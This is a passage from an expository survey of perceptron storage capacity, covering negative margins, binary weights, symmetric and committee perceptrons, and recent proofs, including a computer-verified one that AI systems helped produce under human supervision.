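When κ is negative, the vector w = 0 meets every condition, whatever the data. Shrinking a vector now makes the conditions easier to meet, and stretching it back to unit length may break them, so we can no longer replace the sphere by the ball. Each forbidden cap is smaller than a hemisphere, and removing many of them can leave the sphere in separate pieces. Montanari and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to finding the longest vector in a region bounded by flat faces, whereas a positive margin requires finding the shortest. Many corners of the region may be farther from the origin than all nearby points without being the farthest overall.

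The proof that memorisation fails doesn't depend on the sign of κ, so it still holds when κ is negative. Stojnic's first 2013 paper points out that 1/f(κ) is therefore an upper bound on the capacity at every negative margin, as Talagrand had conjectured. The proof of the matching lower bound no longer works, because it swaps the order of a minimum and a maximum, which isn't justified when κ is negative.

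#### Lowering the upper bound

In the second 2013 paper, Stojnic applied Gordon's theorem to e^(−tξ) instead of to ξ itself. This is the "partially lifted" form of random duality theory. Every positive t gives a valid bound, so one can choose the t that gives the best bound. As t goes to zero, the result approaches the original bound.

A calculation for small t shows when the exponential helps. If t is measured in units of √n, the previously negligible variable z improves the bound on ξ/√n by t/2, while random fluctuations in the two square roots weaken it by t/2 times the sum of their variances. One of these roots is the length of h, which has variance one half, so the exponential helps when the variance of the other is below one half. This happens for κ below about −0.622. It matches Stojnic's numerical optimisation, where the partially lifted bound is better than the plain one below −0.622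 but no better between −0.622 and zero.

For a lower bound, Montanari and colleagues use a convex substitute for the problem. They choose a random direction and find the vector that reaches farthest in that direction, among all vectors in the ball that meet the conditions. If it has unit length, it is a valid solution for the neuron. They prove that this happens with high probability at every load below 1/Φ(κ). Together with the partially lifted bound this encloses the capacity, though loosely:

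| Margin κ | Gardner's formula | Lower bound on capacity | Upper bound on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4.77 | 3.24 | 4.77 |
| −0.8 | 8.64 | 4.72 | 8.56 |
| −1 | 13.27 | 6.30 | 12.78 |

The improvement at −0.8 is under 1%, and Stojnic warns that the numerical optimisation may contain small errors. At −1 it is nearly 4%.

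#### When replica symmetry breaks

Any upper bound strictly below Gardner's value, however small the difference, shows that the replica calculation is wrong. The likely error is the assumption of replica symmetry, that a single overlap q describes every pair of solutions. If the solutions fall into clusters, two solutions from the same cluster overlap more than two from different clusters, so the assumption fails. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. Its one-step form has two overlaps, one within clusters and one between them. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), which reviews the use of these methods for random logical formulas, calls this the simplest way of breaking the symmetry. Further steps put clusters inside larger clusters, and Parisi's general scheme allows infinitely many levels.

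For very negative margins the error is large. Montanari and colleagues proved that the capacity grows like

log|κ| / Φ(κ)

as κ goes to minus infinity, while Gardner's formula grows like κ²/(2Φ(κ)). At κ = −10 these two leading terms already differ by a factor of about 22. The denominator has a simple source, since Φ(κ) is the fraction of the sphere that each data point forbids. A rough volume estimate suggests a capacity of order 1/Φ(κ), which is nearly right but misses the logarithm.

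Montanari and colleagues use Stojnic's exponential for their upper bound. For the lower bound they use the second moment method, which compares the average of the square of a random quantity with the square of its average. If the quantity is never negative and the two values are of similar size, it must be positive for a non-negligible fraction of data sets. The square of a volume involves pairs of weight vectors, so it depends on their overlaps, and the method works if pairs at right angles dominate. It fails for the plain volume V because solutions tend to lean towards the sum of the flipped points, and therefore towards one another. Montanari and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to solutions with large sums w·x̃ₖ, with the penalty set so that the average sum is zero. This removes the shared lean, and for very negative κ the resulting bound agrees with the upper bound to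 leading order.

#### Full lifting and the present state

The fully lifted theory replaces Gordon's inequality with a gradual change from one problem to the other. It multiplies the matrix term by √s and the vector terms by √(1−s), so that lowering s from 1 to 0 turns the original problem into one with only vectors. Stojnic also splits the vectors into several independent layers, with parameters that set the size of each layer and the order in which to average over them. He then chooses the parameters so that, in the limit of large n, a suitably corrected value stays constant as s changes. The easy problem at s = 0 therefore gives the value of the hard one at s = 1, whereas Gordon's theorem would only bound it. The layers resemble the nested overlaps of Parisi's scheme.

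This equality depends on conditions that the theorem assumes, which Stojnic calls the complete frame of the theory. In most cases the parameters also have to be found numerically. Stojnic (2023) does this for negative margins in *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity*. One level of lifting returns Gardner's formula, which gives 43.77 at κ = −1.5, and a restricted second level returns the exponential bound. The third level changes the capacity by only about 0.1% at all the margins he considers, so the sequence seems to converge very quickly. Closed-form relations that he found between the parameters make the computation manageable.

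Rapid convergence is good evidence that the numbers are close to the theory's limiting value, but it does not test the conditions the theory assumes. In their October 2026 review of the field, Gong and Li still described the rigorous result for real-valued weights as one for κ ≥ 0. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* likewise treats the negative margin as needing the more sophisticated methods. At κ = −1, the bounds in the table, which do not depend on the fully lifted theory's assumptions, still differ by a factor of two.

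## What is the limit when every weight must be plus or minus one?

Binary weights, like a negative margin, make the problem non-convex, so the argument that completed the proof for real weights does not apply. But there are only 2ⁿ candidate weight vectors, so we can count solutions instead of measuring the volume they fill. Let Z be the number of these vectors that memorise a random data set with margin zero.

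A fixed w memorises the data with probability 2⁻ᵐ, because each condition halves its chances. Adding this up over all candidates gives the average of Z:

E[Z] = 2ⁿ · 2⁻ᵐ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Because Z is a whole number, the probability that it is at least one cannot exceed its average. This argument is called the first moment method. At a load of 1 + ε, the probability of success is at most 2^(−εn), which is less than one in a thousand for 200 weights and 210 points. The capacity is therefore at most one, half of what real weights achieve. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024) call this bound trivial in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*.

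### Where the number of solutions reaches zero

Gardner's replica calculation also works for binary weights. The average over the data is the same as before, and only the terms that measure the room for replicas change, because the replicas now sit at the corners of a cube. The calculation predicts that the typical value of (log Z)/n, which physicists call the entropy of the solutions, is

S = E[log(2 cosh(√r·g))] − r(1−q)/2 + α E[log Φ(√q·g/√(1−q))].

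Here q is again the overlap between two typical solutions. The new number r measures how strongly the data favour one sign of a weight over the other. The data exert a pull of size √r·g on each weight, with a different g for each coordinate, and the average of that weight over all solutions is tanh(√r·g). To find q and r, we set the derivatives of S with respect to both of them to zero, which gives

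q = E[tanh²(√r·g)] and r = α E[F(√q·g)²],

where F(t) is the derivative of log Φ(t/√(1−q)) with respect to t.

For real weights, the capacity was the load at which q reaches one. We can see where that happens here. When r is large, tanh² is close to one unless g is very near zero, so 1−q shrinks like √(2/(πr)) and r(1−q)² approaches 2/π. The second equation makes r(1−q)² approach α/2 instead. The two agree only if

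α = 4/π ≈ 1.27,

which the first moment method has just excluded.

Nakajima proved in December 2025 that the equations have exactly one solution at every load below 4/π and none from there on, and that S sinks to minus infinity as the load approaches 4/π. (Ding and Sun had earlier shown uniqueness with one step checked numerically. Nakajima's proof needs no computer, though GPT-5 helped to develop some of its intermediate steps.) The mistake lies in the criterion. When the weights are real, the set of solutions can have an arbitrarily small volume without being empty, so the logarithm of the volume has no lower limit. But Z is a count, so it is either zero or at least one. If S is negative, the formula predicts a count that is below one and shrinks exponentially with n, which can only mean that there are no solutions.

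In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard therefore took the capacity to be the load at which S reaches zero, and found

α_c ≈ 0.833.

At this load, the overlap q between two typical solutions is only about 0.564, so they agree on about 78% of their weights. As the load increases, binary solutions become fewer until none is left, but they stay far apart, whereas real-valued solutions converge on a single direction. At capacity, a neuron with binary weights stores about 0.83 bits per weight, compared with two bits for real weights.

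### Why the average count misleads

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 binary weights and the data set has 900 points, a load of 0.9. The average number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, yet almost every large data set at this load has no solution. The average is high only because rare data sets have enormous numbers of solutions.

Gong and Li point out that these data sets can be recognised by the sum of their flipped points, h = x̃₁ + … + x̃ₘ. In a typical Gaussian data set, the squared length of h is about mn. We can sample the data sets that dominate the average by picking a weight vector w first and then drawing only data that w fits, which makes each data set more likely in proportion to its number of solutions. If we scale w to unit length, each flipped point then has an average component of √(2/π) along w. Together, these components add (2/π)m² to the squared length of h, making it about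 53% larger than usual at a load of 0.833. For independent Gaussian points, a sum that long is exponentially unlikely.

At small loads, the gap between the typical count and the average is known exactly. Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues (2022) proved in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities* that the formula for S is correct at these loads, as Talagrand had done by another method. Expanding S for small α shows that the typical count is smaller than the average by a factor of about e^(α²n/π²). This factor is close to one only when α²n is small, and at any fixed positive load it grows exponentially with n.

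To prove that solutions exist, we need a bound in the other direction. The second moment method, which Montanari and colleagues used for very negative margins, supplies one:

P(Z ≥ 1) ≥ E[Z]² / E[Z²].

E[Z²] is the average number of pairs of solutions. Two weight vectors with overlap ρ both meet a given condition with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

Most pairs of binary vectors have an overlap near zero, and for small ρ the number of pairs with overlap ρ falls off like e^(−ρ²n/2). But the chance that both members of a pair fit the data grows like e^(2αρn/π). Because this exponent is linear in ρ and the first is quadratic, the growth outweighs the decline at small positive overlaps, however small the load. E[Z²] is therefore exponentially larger than E[Z]². At a load of 0.5 their ratio grows like e^(0.043n), so the lower bound on the probability of success tends to zero even though solutions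 almost certainly exist.

Both methods therefore fail because of the shared lean towards h, as the plain second moment does for negative margins.

### A neuron without the lean

If this diagnosis is right, the moment methods should work in a model whose solutions average to zero. The symmetric binary perceptron, introduced by Aubin and colleagues, is one such model. It requires each sum, divided by √n, to lie in [−κ, κ] instead of above a threshold. Replacing w by −w doesn't change the size of any sum, so solutions come in opposite pairs and their average is exactly zero.

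A fixed w meets one condition with probability p = P(|g| ≤ κ), so the average number of solutions is 2ⁿpᵐ. It changes from exponentially large to exponentially small at

α_c = −log 2 / log P(|g| ≤ κ).

Gong and Li report that the first and second moment methods together prove that this is the capacity. It is about 0.72 for κ = 0.5, 1.82 for κ = 1 and 14.9 for κ = 2.

The second moment method works because the probability that two weight vectors both meet a condition now stays the same when their overlap ρ changes sign. Near zero, this probability grows with ρ² rather than ρ, so the fall in the number of pairs can outweigh this growth. For κ = 1, expanding both effects to second order shows that the contribution from pairs still has a local maximum at zero overlap up to a load of about 1.99, which is above the capacity. The full proof also has to rule out a larger contribution from pairs with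 large overlaps. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly also showed that the ratio Z/E[Z] has a lognormal limit, so below capacity the typical count is within a constant factor of its average.

A band with κ ≈ 0.674 isolates the effect of the lean. Half of all normal values fall inside this band, so each condition is as hard to meet as it is for the ordinary neuron, and the average number of solutions is again 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The symmetric model then has a capacity of one, compared with 0.833 for the ordinary neuron.

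### From the first bounds to a conditional proof

For almost a decade after Krauth and Mézard's prediction, nobody could prove even that the capacity is strictly less than one. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche proved it in 1998, with an upper bound of 0.9963, and also showed that the capacity is greater than some positive constant. Talagrand found a different proof in 1999, without an explicit upper bound.

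Twenty years later, Ding and Sun reached 0.833 from below. Their proof removes the lean before counting pairs, and for this it needs a description of the centre of the solution set. Let μ be the average of all solutions for a given data set. Its coordinate μᵢ is close to one if nearly all solutions have +1 in position i. The TAP equations, named after David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer, express μ through the data:

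μᵢ = tanh( Σₖ x̃ₖᵢ pₖ/√n + c μᵢ ) for each weight i,

pₖ = F( Σᵢ x̃ₖᵢ μᵢ/√n − (1−q) pₖ ) for each data point k.

The number pₖ measures how hard data point k pushes on the weights. It is large when μ puts the point near the boundary or on the wrong side, and small when μ puts it well inside the correct side. The first equation adds up these pushes on each weight. The extra terms correct for feedback. Each point shifts μ, which changes that point's own sum by about (1−q)pₖ, and this change has to be subtracted. The constant c, equal to −α E[F′(√q·g)], does the same for the weights. Averaged over all weights and all points, the TAP equations reduce to the two replica equations for q and r.

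An iterative procedure called approximate message passing computes a near-solution of the TAP equations. Each step uses only a few linear combinations of the data. This simplifies the analysis for Gaussian data, because the remaining randomness is still Gaussian once these combinations are fixed.

Ding and Sun hold the output of this procedure fixed and apply the second moment method to the number of solutions that have the predicted correlation with it. Once the component these solutions share is subtracted, the remainders have no preferred direction, much as in the symmetric model, and the average of the squared count is now within a constant factor of the square of the average.

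One step depends on a numerical condition. Let λ be the overlap that two solutions have beyond their shared lean, so that λ is 0 for an unrelated pair and 1 for two copies of the same solution. The condition concerns the exponential rate at which pairs with a given λ contribute to the second moment, relative to the square of the average, at the predicted capacity. This rate must be zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and negative at every other λ, so pairs with an intermediate degree of similarity contribute less than unrelated pairs. The curve must also bend downwards at 0 and rise as it approaches 1. The rate is zero for identical pairs because the entropy is zero at capacity. The expression for the rate is explicit but contains integrals with no closed form. Ding and Sun first checked the condition with ordinary numerical integration, and the journal version, Ding and Sun (2025), still states it as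 a hypothesis.

The theorem had another gap. The second moment method loses a constant factor, so it shows only that the probability of success stays above some positive constant at loads below 0.833. The sharp-threshold theorems close this gap by showing that the probability falls from near one to near zero within a narrow window. If the probability stays above a positive constant at some load, the window can't lie below that load, so the probability tends to one at any smaller load. Xu's theorem does not cover the Gaussian inputs that Ding and Sun's argument uses, but in 2023 Nakajima and Sun proved the corresponding result for Gaussian inputs and many other distributions.

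### Closing in from above

Until recently, the best published upper bound with a full proof was 0.9963, although Krauth and Mézard's paper sketches an argument for 0.847. Altschuler and Tikhomirov completed that argument, which is short enough to give here.

Rotating all the Gaussian inputs together does not change their distribution, so we can keep the data fixed and randomly rotate the cube of binary weight vectors instead. Each of the cube's 2ⁿ corners is then uniformly distributed on the sphere. If V is the fraction of real weight vectors on the sphere that memorise the data, the average number of corners that do so is 2ⁿV. By Shcherbina and Tirozzi's theorem, (log V)/n is close to Gardner's value for almost all data sets, so almost none has a binary solution once that value falls below −log 2.

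Gardner's value is a minimum over q, so any particular q gives an upper bound on it. For q = ½ the last term of Gardner's expression contains the average of log Φ(g). Since Φ(g) is uniformly distributed between zero and one, this average is exactly −1, and the whole expression becomes

½ − ½ log 2 − α.

It is below −log 2 when α is greater than (1 + log 2)/2, or about 0.8466. The best choice of q, about 0.504, hardly improves this threshold.

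The argument does better than the plain first moment because it holds V at its typical value, so data sets with an unusually large solution region no longer inflate the average. But it still averages over all positions of the cube, including rare ones where the region contains a great many corners. At loads between 0.833 and 0.847, these rare positions can make the average number of corners in the region large even though there are usually none.

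Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, used the TAP equations again, this time to remove the remaining excess from the upper bound. He calculated the average number of solutions in a modified model whose data are constructed to have a given near-solution of the TAP equations. Fixing this near-solution excludes the atypical data sets that distort the plain average, so a first-moment calculation is enough to show that no solutions exist above 0.833.

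Huang's proof also needed a numerical condition. In a typical solution, the weights that feel a pull x have average value tanh(x). Other weight vectors may follow the pulls more closely, less closely or in a different pattern, and Huang describes the relevant patterns by

tanh(λ₁x + λ₂ tanh(x)).

Each pair (λ₁, λ₂) has an exponential rate for the average number of solutions with that pattern at the predicted capacity. The condition requires this rate to be at most zero everywhere in the plane. The rate is exactly zero at (1, 0), the typical pattern. If it were positive for some other pattern, the average would not rule out solutions of that kind. Huang did not rigorously verify this condition, but did rigorously verify the other numerical inputs, apart from a few constants taken from Ding and Sun.

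### Two conditions checked by computer

Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions in July 2026. With them, the largest number of points that n binary weights can memorise, divided by n, converges in probability to

α_c ≈ 0.8330786.

The proof uses interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it and rounds the endpoints outwards. If the interval for a function over a small cell lies below zero, the function is negative at every point of that cell. A finite number of these checks can therefore prove an inequality over a whole region.

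Huang's condition could not be checked directly because the plane of possible (λ₁, λ₂) is unbounded and, in some directions, the rate moves back towards zero farther out. Shmalo instead describes each pattern by the average of its product with the pull and the average of its product with tanh of the pull. Because the pattern only takes values between −1 and 1, the possible pairs of averages fill a bounded convex region, which a few thousand cells can cover.

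The other difficulty is the point where the rate is exactly zero. However fine the cells are, any interval around zero contains positive numbers, so the interval bounds cannot rule out a positive rate there. Near this point, Shmalo works along rays instead. On each ray, an upper bound for the rate starts at zero with zero slope, and Shmalo uses the computer to certify that this bound curves downwards, so the rate never becomes positive.

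Ding and Sun's condition involves only one variable, but it is similarly hard to check at both zeros. Some constants in an early version of their paper also failed the interval check near λ = 1, so the proof uses corrected values. The smallest safety margins in the calculation are around 0.001.

Two AI systems did most of the work. Anthropic's Fable 5 devised the change of coordinates and the argument along rays, and wrote most of the code and the first manuscript. OpenAI's Codex then audited the result, repaired parts of it and completed the final runs. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the long unattended sessions and reviewed the mathematics. Independent cross-checks found two errors: an error bound that was too tight and a wrong sign in a second derivative. Interval arithmetic could not have caught either, because it guarantees that the arithmetic is right but doesn't check the formulas.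 Both errors were corrected before the final runs.

Specialists now treat the capacity at zero margin as established, as in Chen and Mourrat's *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (2026). Nakajima and Sun showed that the threshold is the same when the inputs are made of plus and minus ones. Krauth and Mézard's method also predicts a capacity for other margins, but the completed proof covers only κ = 0.

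### A formula that allows mistakes

The replica calculation predicts more than the capacity. It also describes weight vectors that misclassify some of the points. To include them, we can give each w a score that depends on how well it does at every point, and add up the scores:

Z_U = Σ_w exp( Σₖ U(w·x̃ₖ/√n) ).

If U is zero for a correctly classified point and −β for a misclassified one, each mistake multiplies the score of w by e^(−β). If β is infinite, any mistake makes the score zero, so Z_U equals Z, the number of solutions. The limit of (1/n)E[log Z_U] for large n is called the free energy, up to sign. It determines how many mistakes a typical weight vector makes when the penalty is β.

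Talagrand's theorem and that of Bolthausen and colleagues give the free energy only at small loads, where a single overlap q describes all pairs. In September 2026 OpenAI published a formula for every load. It replaces the numbers q and r by two increasing functions q(u) and h(u), with u between 0 and 1, so that it can describe any nesting of clusters inside clusters. Apart from a constant log 2, the free energy is

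inf over q of sup over h of { α V[q] + ℓ[h] + ½ ∫₀¹ q(u)h(u) du }.

Here V[q] is the contribution of one data point and ℓ[h] that of one weight, each computed by averaging over the levels of the hierarchy in turn. If q and h are both constant, the expression in braces reduces to the replica-symmetric expression for the same U.

According to Chen and Mourrat, OpenAI's main theorem covers every bounded function U, including the penalty −β for any finite β. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) note in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* that a further theorem extends the result to some unbounded functions. They derive the same expression with their own calculation, which adds weights and data points in stages.

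The formula comes from a large release of papers written by an unreleased OpenAI model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of that release, quotes its documentation as saying the papers are at different stages of verification. Outside the release, Daniel Fu and Youngtak Sohn confirmed the formula in October 2026 for functions U with bounded slope. This class excludes a penalty per mistake, because such a penalty jumps suddenly.

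Chen and Mourrat give a reason for the shape of OpenAI's formula. They connect the original problem to one in which weights and data points no longer interact, and expect the free energy to change along the way according to a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of equation from classical mechanics. Such equations usually have an explicit solution only if the starting condition, or the equation itself, is convex. Here the starting condition is the sum of a part for the weights and a part for the data points. Chen and Mourrat prove that it is enough for the weights' part to be convex, which it always is for binary weights, whatever the function U. The explicit solution matches OpenAI's formula, but they fully prove that it gives the free energy only for a smaller class of functions U.

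The main theorem does not by itself give the capacity, because a bounded U cannot rule out mistakes entirely. A weight vector with, say, √n mistakes has a score of e^(−β√n). The logarithm of this score divided by n tends to zero, just as for a perfect solution, so the free energy cannot be used to distinguish the two, however large the finite penalty. Proving that a perfect solution exists required the restricted count of Ding and Sun.

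## How much more can a committee of sign neurons memorise?

A single neuron with n real weights memorises about 2n random points. If we divide the same weights among several neurons and let them vote, each point needs only a majority of correct votes, and different neurons can form that majority for different points. This freedom should let the committee memorise more points than the single neuron.

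In the tree committee, whose d hidden neurons read separate blocks of n/d inputs, α is still the number of points per weight. In a fully connected committee, every hidden neuron reads all n inputs. Setting the weights outside each neuron's block to zero turns it into a tree, so it can store at least as many points. But it has nd weights instead of n, so we divide its number of points by nd to compare the two fairly. All weights in this section are real numbers, and d is again odd.

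### Counting tables of votes

Cover's formula gives an upper bound. Suppose we write the outputs of the hidden neurons in a table with one row for each data point and one column for each neuron. The network's output for each data point is the majority sign in its row, so networks with the same table give the data the same labels.

Each column is a labelling of m points by a neuron with n/d weights, and there are C(m, n/d) of these. The network can therefore produce at most C(m, n/d)ᵈ tables, and no more than that many of the 2ᵐ possible labellings. The probability that it can memorise random labels is at most

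C(m, n/d)ᵈ / 2ᵐ.

When m is more than twice n/d, C(m, n/d) grows like 2 to the power m·h(1/(dα)), where

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂(1−x)

is the binary entropy and 1/(dα) is the number of weights in one neuron divided by the number of points. The bound on the probability shrinks exponentially if d·h(1/(dα)) is less than one. The capacity is therefore at most the load that solves

d · h(1/(dα)) = 1.

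For one neuron, h must equal one, which happens only at x = ½, so the bound is α = 2, which is exact. For three neurons, h must equal one third, which happens at x ≈ 0.0615, so the bound is 1/(3 × 0.0615), or about 5.421. For five neurons, the bound is 6.425. Even in a small network with 300 weights divided among three neurons, the probability of memorising 1,800 random points is below 10⁻³⁷.

Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin published bounds of this kind in *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989). For fully connected networks whose output is a fixed Boolean function of the hidden neurons, their upper bound is of order nd log d points. They also calculated the capacity directly in a few low-dimensional cases, where it exceeded 2n but was well below the upper bound.

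The argument doesn't depend on the output being a majority. It gives the same bound for any fixed rule that combines the d votes, so a bound that uses the majority rule could be lower.

### How far three numbers must move

Stojnic found such a bound in 2023, the first rigorous improvement for small committees in more than thirty years. The proof extends the argument for a single neuron. That argument used Gordon's theorem to replace the sums w·x̃ₖ with independent normal numbers, and memorisation failed if those numbers were farther than √n from every list that meets all the conditions.

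A committee has d such sums for each data point, one from each hidden neuron. With the labels absorbed into the inputs, a majority of the d sums must be positive. Stojnic applies Gordon's theorem once for each hidden neuron, which replaces all the sums with a table G of independent standard normal numbers with m rows and d columns. Each row of G has a squared distance s to the nearest row with a positive majority. The distance from G to the nearest table whose rows all have a positive majority is the square root of the sum of s over the m rows, which is close to √(m·E[s]) when m is large.

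The weights of one hidden neuron can make up a distance of about √(n/d). All d neurons together can make up at most √n, because the squares add. Memorisation therefore fails with high probability if m·E[cost] is larger than n, and the capacity is at most

1 / E[cost].

With d = 1, the cost is g² when g is negative and zero otherwise. Its mean is one half, and the bound is 2, as it should be.

For d = 3, the cost of a triple of normal numbers depends on how many of them are positive:

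- Two or three are positive with probability 1/2. The majority is already right, so the cost is zero.
- Exactly one is positive with probability 3/8. One of the two negative numbers has to rise to zero, and it is cheaper to move the one closer to zero. The cost is the smaller of their squares.
- None is positive with probability 1/8. Two numbers have to rise to zero, so the cost is the sum of the two smallest squares.

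(Reaching zero is enough for this calculation, since any further movement, however small, makes the number positive.)

In the middle case, we need the mean of the smaller of a² and b², where a and b are independent standard normal variables. The smaller square is half the sum of the two minus half their absolute difference. The sum has mean 2. The absolute difference is |a − b|·|a + b|, and a − b and a + b are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2. Each factor has mean 2/√π, so the absolute difference has mean 4/π. The smaller square therefore has mean 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. A longer calculation gives a mean of 2 − 2√3/π, or about 0.897, for the sum of the two smallest of three such squares.

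Putting the cases together,

E[cost] = (1/8)(0.897) + (3/8)(0.363) ≈ 0.2484,

and its reciprocal is 4.025. Three sign neurons in a tree therefore cannot memorise more than about 4.025 random points per weight.

The same method works for larger committees. If a row is k votes short of a majority, we raise its k negative entries closest to zero up to zero. With five neurons, a row is one vote short with probability 10/32, two short with probability 5/32 and three short with probability 1/32. Averaging the squared distance moved over all rows gives a bound of 5.769.

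Two groups of physicists had already predicted these values in 1992, using the replica method and assuming replica symmetry. One group was Eli Barkai, David Hansel and Haim Sompolinsky, and the other was Andreas Engel and colleagues. Stojnic proved that the true capacity cannot be higher.

The argument gives no matching lower bound, because the proof of the lower bound for a single neuron needed convexity, which a majority vote does not preserve. The triples (1, 1, −3) and (−3, 1, 1) both have a positive majority, but their midpoint (−1, 1, −1) has a negative one.

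### Lower values for three neurons

The true capacity is in fact lower than 4.025. Stojnic (2023), in *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons*, applied the partially lifted method, which puts the comparison inside an exponential. The gain is much larger than it was for a single neuron with a negative margin:

| Hidden neurons d | Counting bound | Plain duality bound (equal to replica symmetry) | Lifted bound |
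|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.025 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 6.43 | 5.769 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 7.05 | 7.31 | 4.39 |

The exponential helps because the distance from G to the nearest acceptable table varies little between random tables. Most rows either add nothing to this distance or have a vote we can change while adding little to it.

The bounds in all three columns are proven. For three neurons, the lifted bound of 3.43 is below the replica-symmetric value of 4.025, which proves that replica symmetry gives the wrong capacity.

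Physicists had already concluded this in 1992 from the replica calculation itself. Monasson and Zecchina quote the results for d = 3 in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*. Replica symmetry starts to fail at a load of 1.8, and the calculation with one step of symmetry breaking puts the capacity at about 3.0. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and the Kuhn-Tucker Cavity Method* reports the same drop, from 4.02 to about 3.0. The lower value is a prediction consistent with the proved upper bound of 3.43.

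Monasson and Zecchina explain what happens to the solutions at loads between 1.8 and 3.0. All the weight choices that produce the same table of votes form a convex region, or cell. The solution set is the union of the cells whose tables have the right majority in every row. At small loads there are exponentially many of these cells, and two randomly chosen solutions almost always lie in different ones. Their overlap is nearly the same each time, so replica symmetry can hold even though the solution set is divided into cells. Above 1.8, the cells gather into a limited number of large clusters, each still containing exponentially many cells.

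Counting the cells gives another estimate of the capacity, because solutions exist only while at least one cell does. For three neurons, Monasson and Zecchina's replica-symmetric count of all the cells reaches zero at a load of about 3.5. This is slightly above even Stojnic's later upper bound, so the count itself needs symmetry breaking. Their count of the cells that make up most of the solution volume reaches zero at about 2.9, close to the predicted capacity.

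### What three neurons can certainly memorise

A simple argument gives a lower bound. Divide the data into three equal groups and assign each group to a different pair of hidden neurons, which both have to label it correctly. Every point then has two correct votes out of three, whatever the remaining neuron does. Each neuron is responsible for 2m/3 points and has n/3 weights, so by Cover's result it succeeds with high probability if

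2m/3 < 2 · n/3,

that is, if m is less than n. A tree with three neurons can therefore memorise at least one random point per weight.

This arrangement doesn't use the votes that a neuron gets right by chance. We can use them by choosing the weights of one neuron at a time. Suppose there are nearly 4,000 points, and each of the three neurons has 1,000 weights, so it can fit nearly 2,000 of them.

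The first neuron fits 2,000 of the 4,000 points. Its weights do not depend on the other 2,000, so it gets about half of these right by chance, which leaves about 1,000 points without a correct vote. The second neuron fits those 1,000 and another 1,000 that the first neuron got right, which now have the two correct votes they need. The first neuron also got the remaining 2,000 points right, and the second gets about half of these right by chance, so another 1,000 points have two correct votes. The third neuron fits the last 2,000 points, which have one correct vote each.

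The network has memorised nearly 4,000 points with 3,000 weights, so the capacity is at least 4/3. The method works because each neuron receives a separate block of independent inputs, so the points left for the next neuron are completely random in its own block, whatever the earlier neurons did.

A single neuron can store two points per weight, and neither argument shows that a tree of three neurons with the same number of weights can store more. The tree cannot simply reproduce the single neuron's outputs, because each of its hidden neurons receives only a third of the inputs. Together with the lifted bound, these arguments place the tree's capacity between 4/3 and 3.43 points per weight. If the predicted value of 3.0 is correct, splitting the weights among three neurons increases the capacity by half.

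### Growth with the number of neurons

At d = 7, the plain duality bound is 7.31, already above the counting bound of 7.05. The gap widens for larger d because the duality bound grows faster.

In a wide committee, a row of normal numbers that lacks a majority is typically short by a number of votes of order √d. About half of its d entries are negative, so there are always some very close to zero, and the cheapest √d of them lie within a distance of order 1/√d. Raising √d entries, each at a squared cost of order 1/d, costs about 1/√d in total. The reciprocal grows like √d, and Stojnic calculated the constant:

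plain duality bound ≈ 6√(2/π) · √d ≈ 4.79√d.

The counting bound grows only like log₂ d. In wide committees, h(x) is close to x log₂(e/x), so the equation for the bound becomes α = log₂(e·d·α). For 101 neurons, the bound is about 11.6 points per weight.

The replica-symmetric prediction has the same formula as the plain duality bound, so it also grows like √d. From d = 7 onwards it exceeds a proved upper limit on the capacity, so it cannot be right. Barkai, Engel and their colleagues noticed the contradiction in 1992, so both groups went on to break the symmetry.

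*Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Urbanczik, 2002) explains why the capacity grows with d. Two weight vectors for the same hidden neuron, separated by a small angle θ, have an overlap of about 1 − θ²/2, but their votes (the signs of their sums) disagree on a fraction θ/π of random inputs. At θ = 0.01 the overlap is 0.99995, while the correlation between the votes is only 0.9936. A small change in the weights therefore changes the votes much more than it changes the sums.

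For a single neuron, the pressure from the data and the resistance from the shrinking room on the sphere both grow like 1/θ² as the angle θ shrinks, so a large enough load α forces the angle to zero. In a very wide committee, the pressure grows only like α/θ. The resistance is stronger at small angles, so no finite load forces the angle to zero, and the capacity per weight must grow without limit as neurons are added.

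This calculation treats the sum of the votes as a normal variable, which is accurate only if two solutions differ in enough votes. With one step of symmetry breaking, solutions from the same cluster become similar extremely quickly as the load rises, so the approximation is reliable only for loads well below √(ln d). Urbanczik concludes that the capacity should grow at least as fast as √(ln d), which is consistent with the counting bound.

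#### The constant in front

In *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, Monasson and Zecchina (1995) found the constant by counting cells. To leading order, their result follows from dividing the volume of the solution set by the volume of one cell.

The m data points cut the weight space of each hidden neuron with m hyperplanes. As the neuron has only n/d weights, a typical cell is about 1/(αd) wide in each direction. Over all n weights of the network, its volume is about (αd)⁻ⁿ, in which the factor d⁻ⁿ matters most because α grows much more slowly than d. The volume of the whole solution set, as a fraction of weight space, shrinks like

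exp(−π²α²n/256).

The number of cells is therefore about dⁿ · exp(−π²α²n/256). It reaches one when ln d = π²α²/256, which gives

α_c ≈ (16/π) √(ln d) ≈ 5.09 √(ln d).

This is a prediction, which Monasson and Zecchina base on "expect[ing]" the capacity to coincide with the load at which the cells run out. They support their use of replica symmetry with a stability test. The replica-symmetric count of cells is unstable for any finite d, but the instability shrinks like 1/d, so they argue that the count becomes exact in the limit of many hidden neurons.

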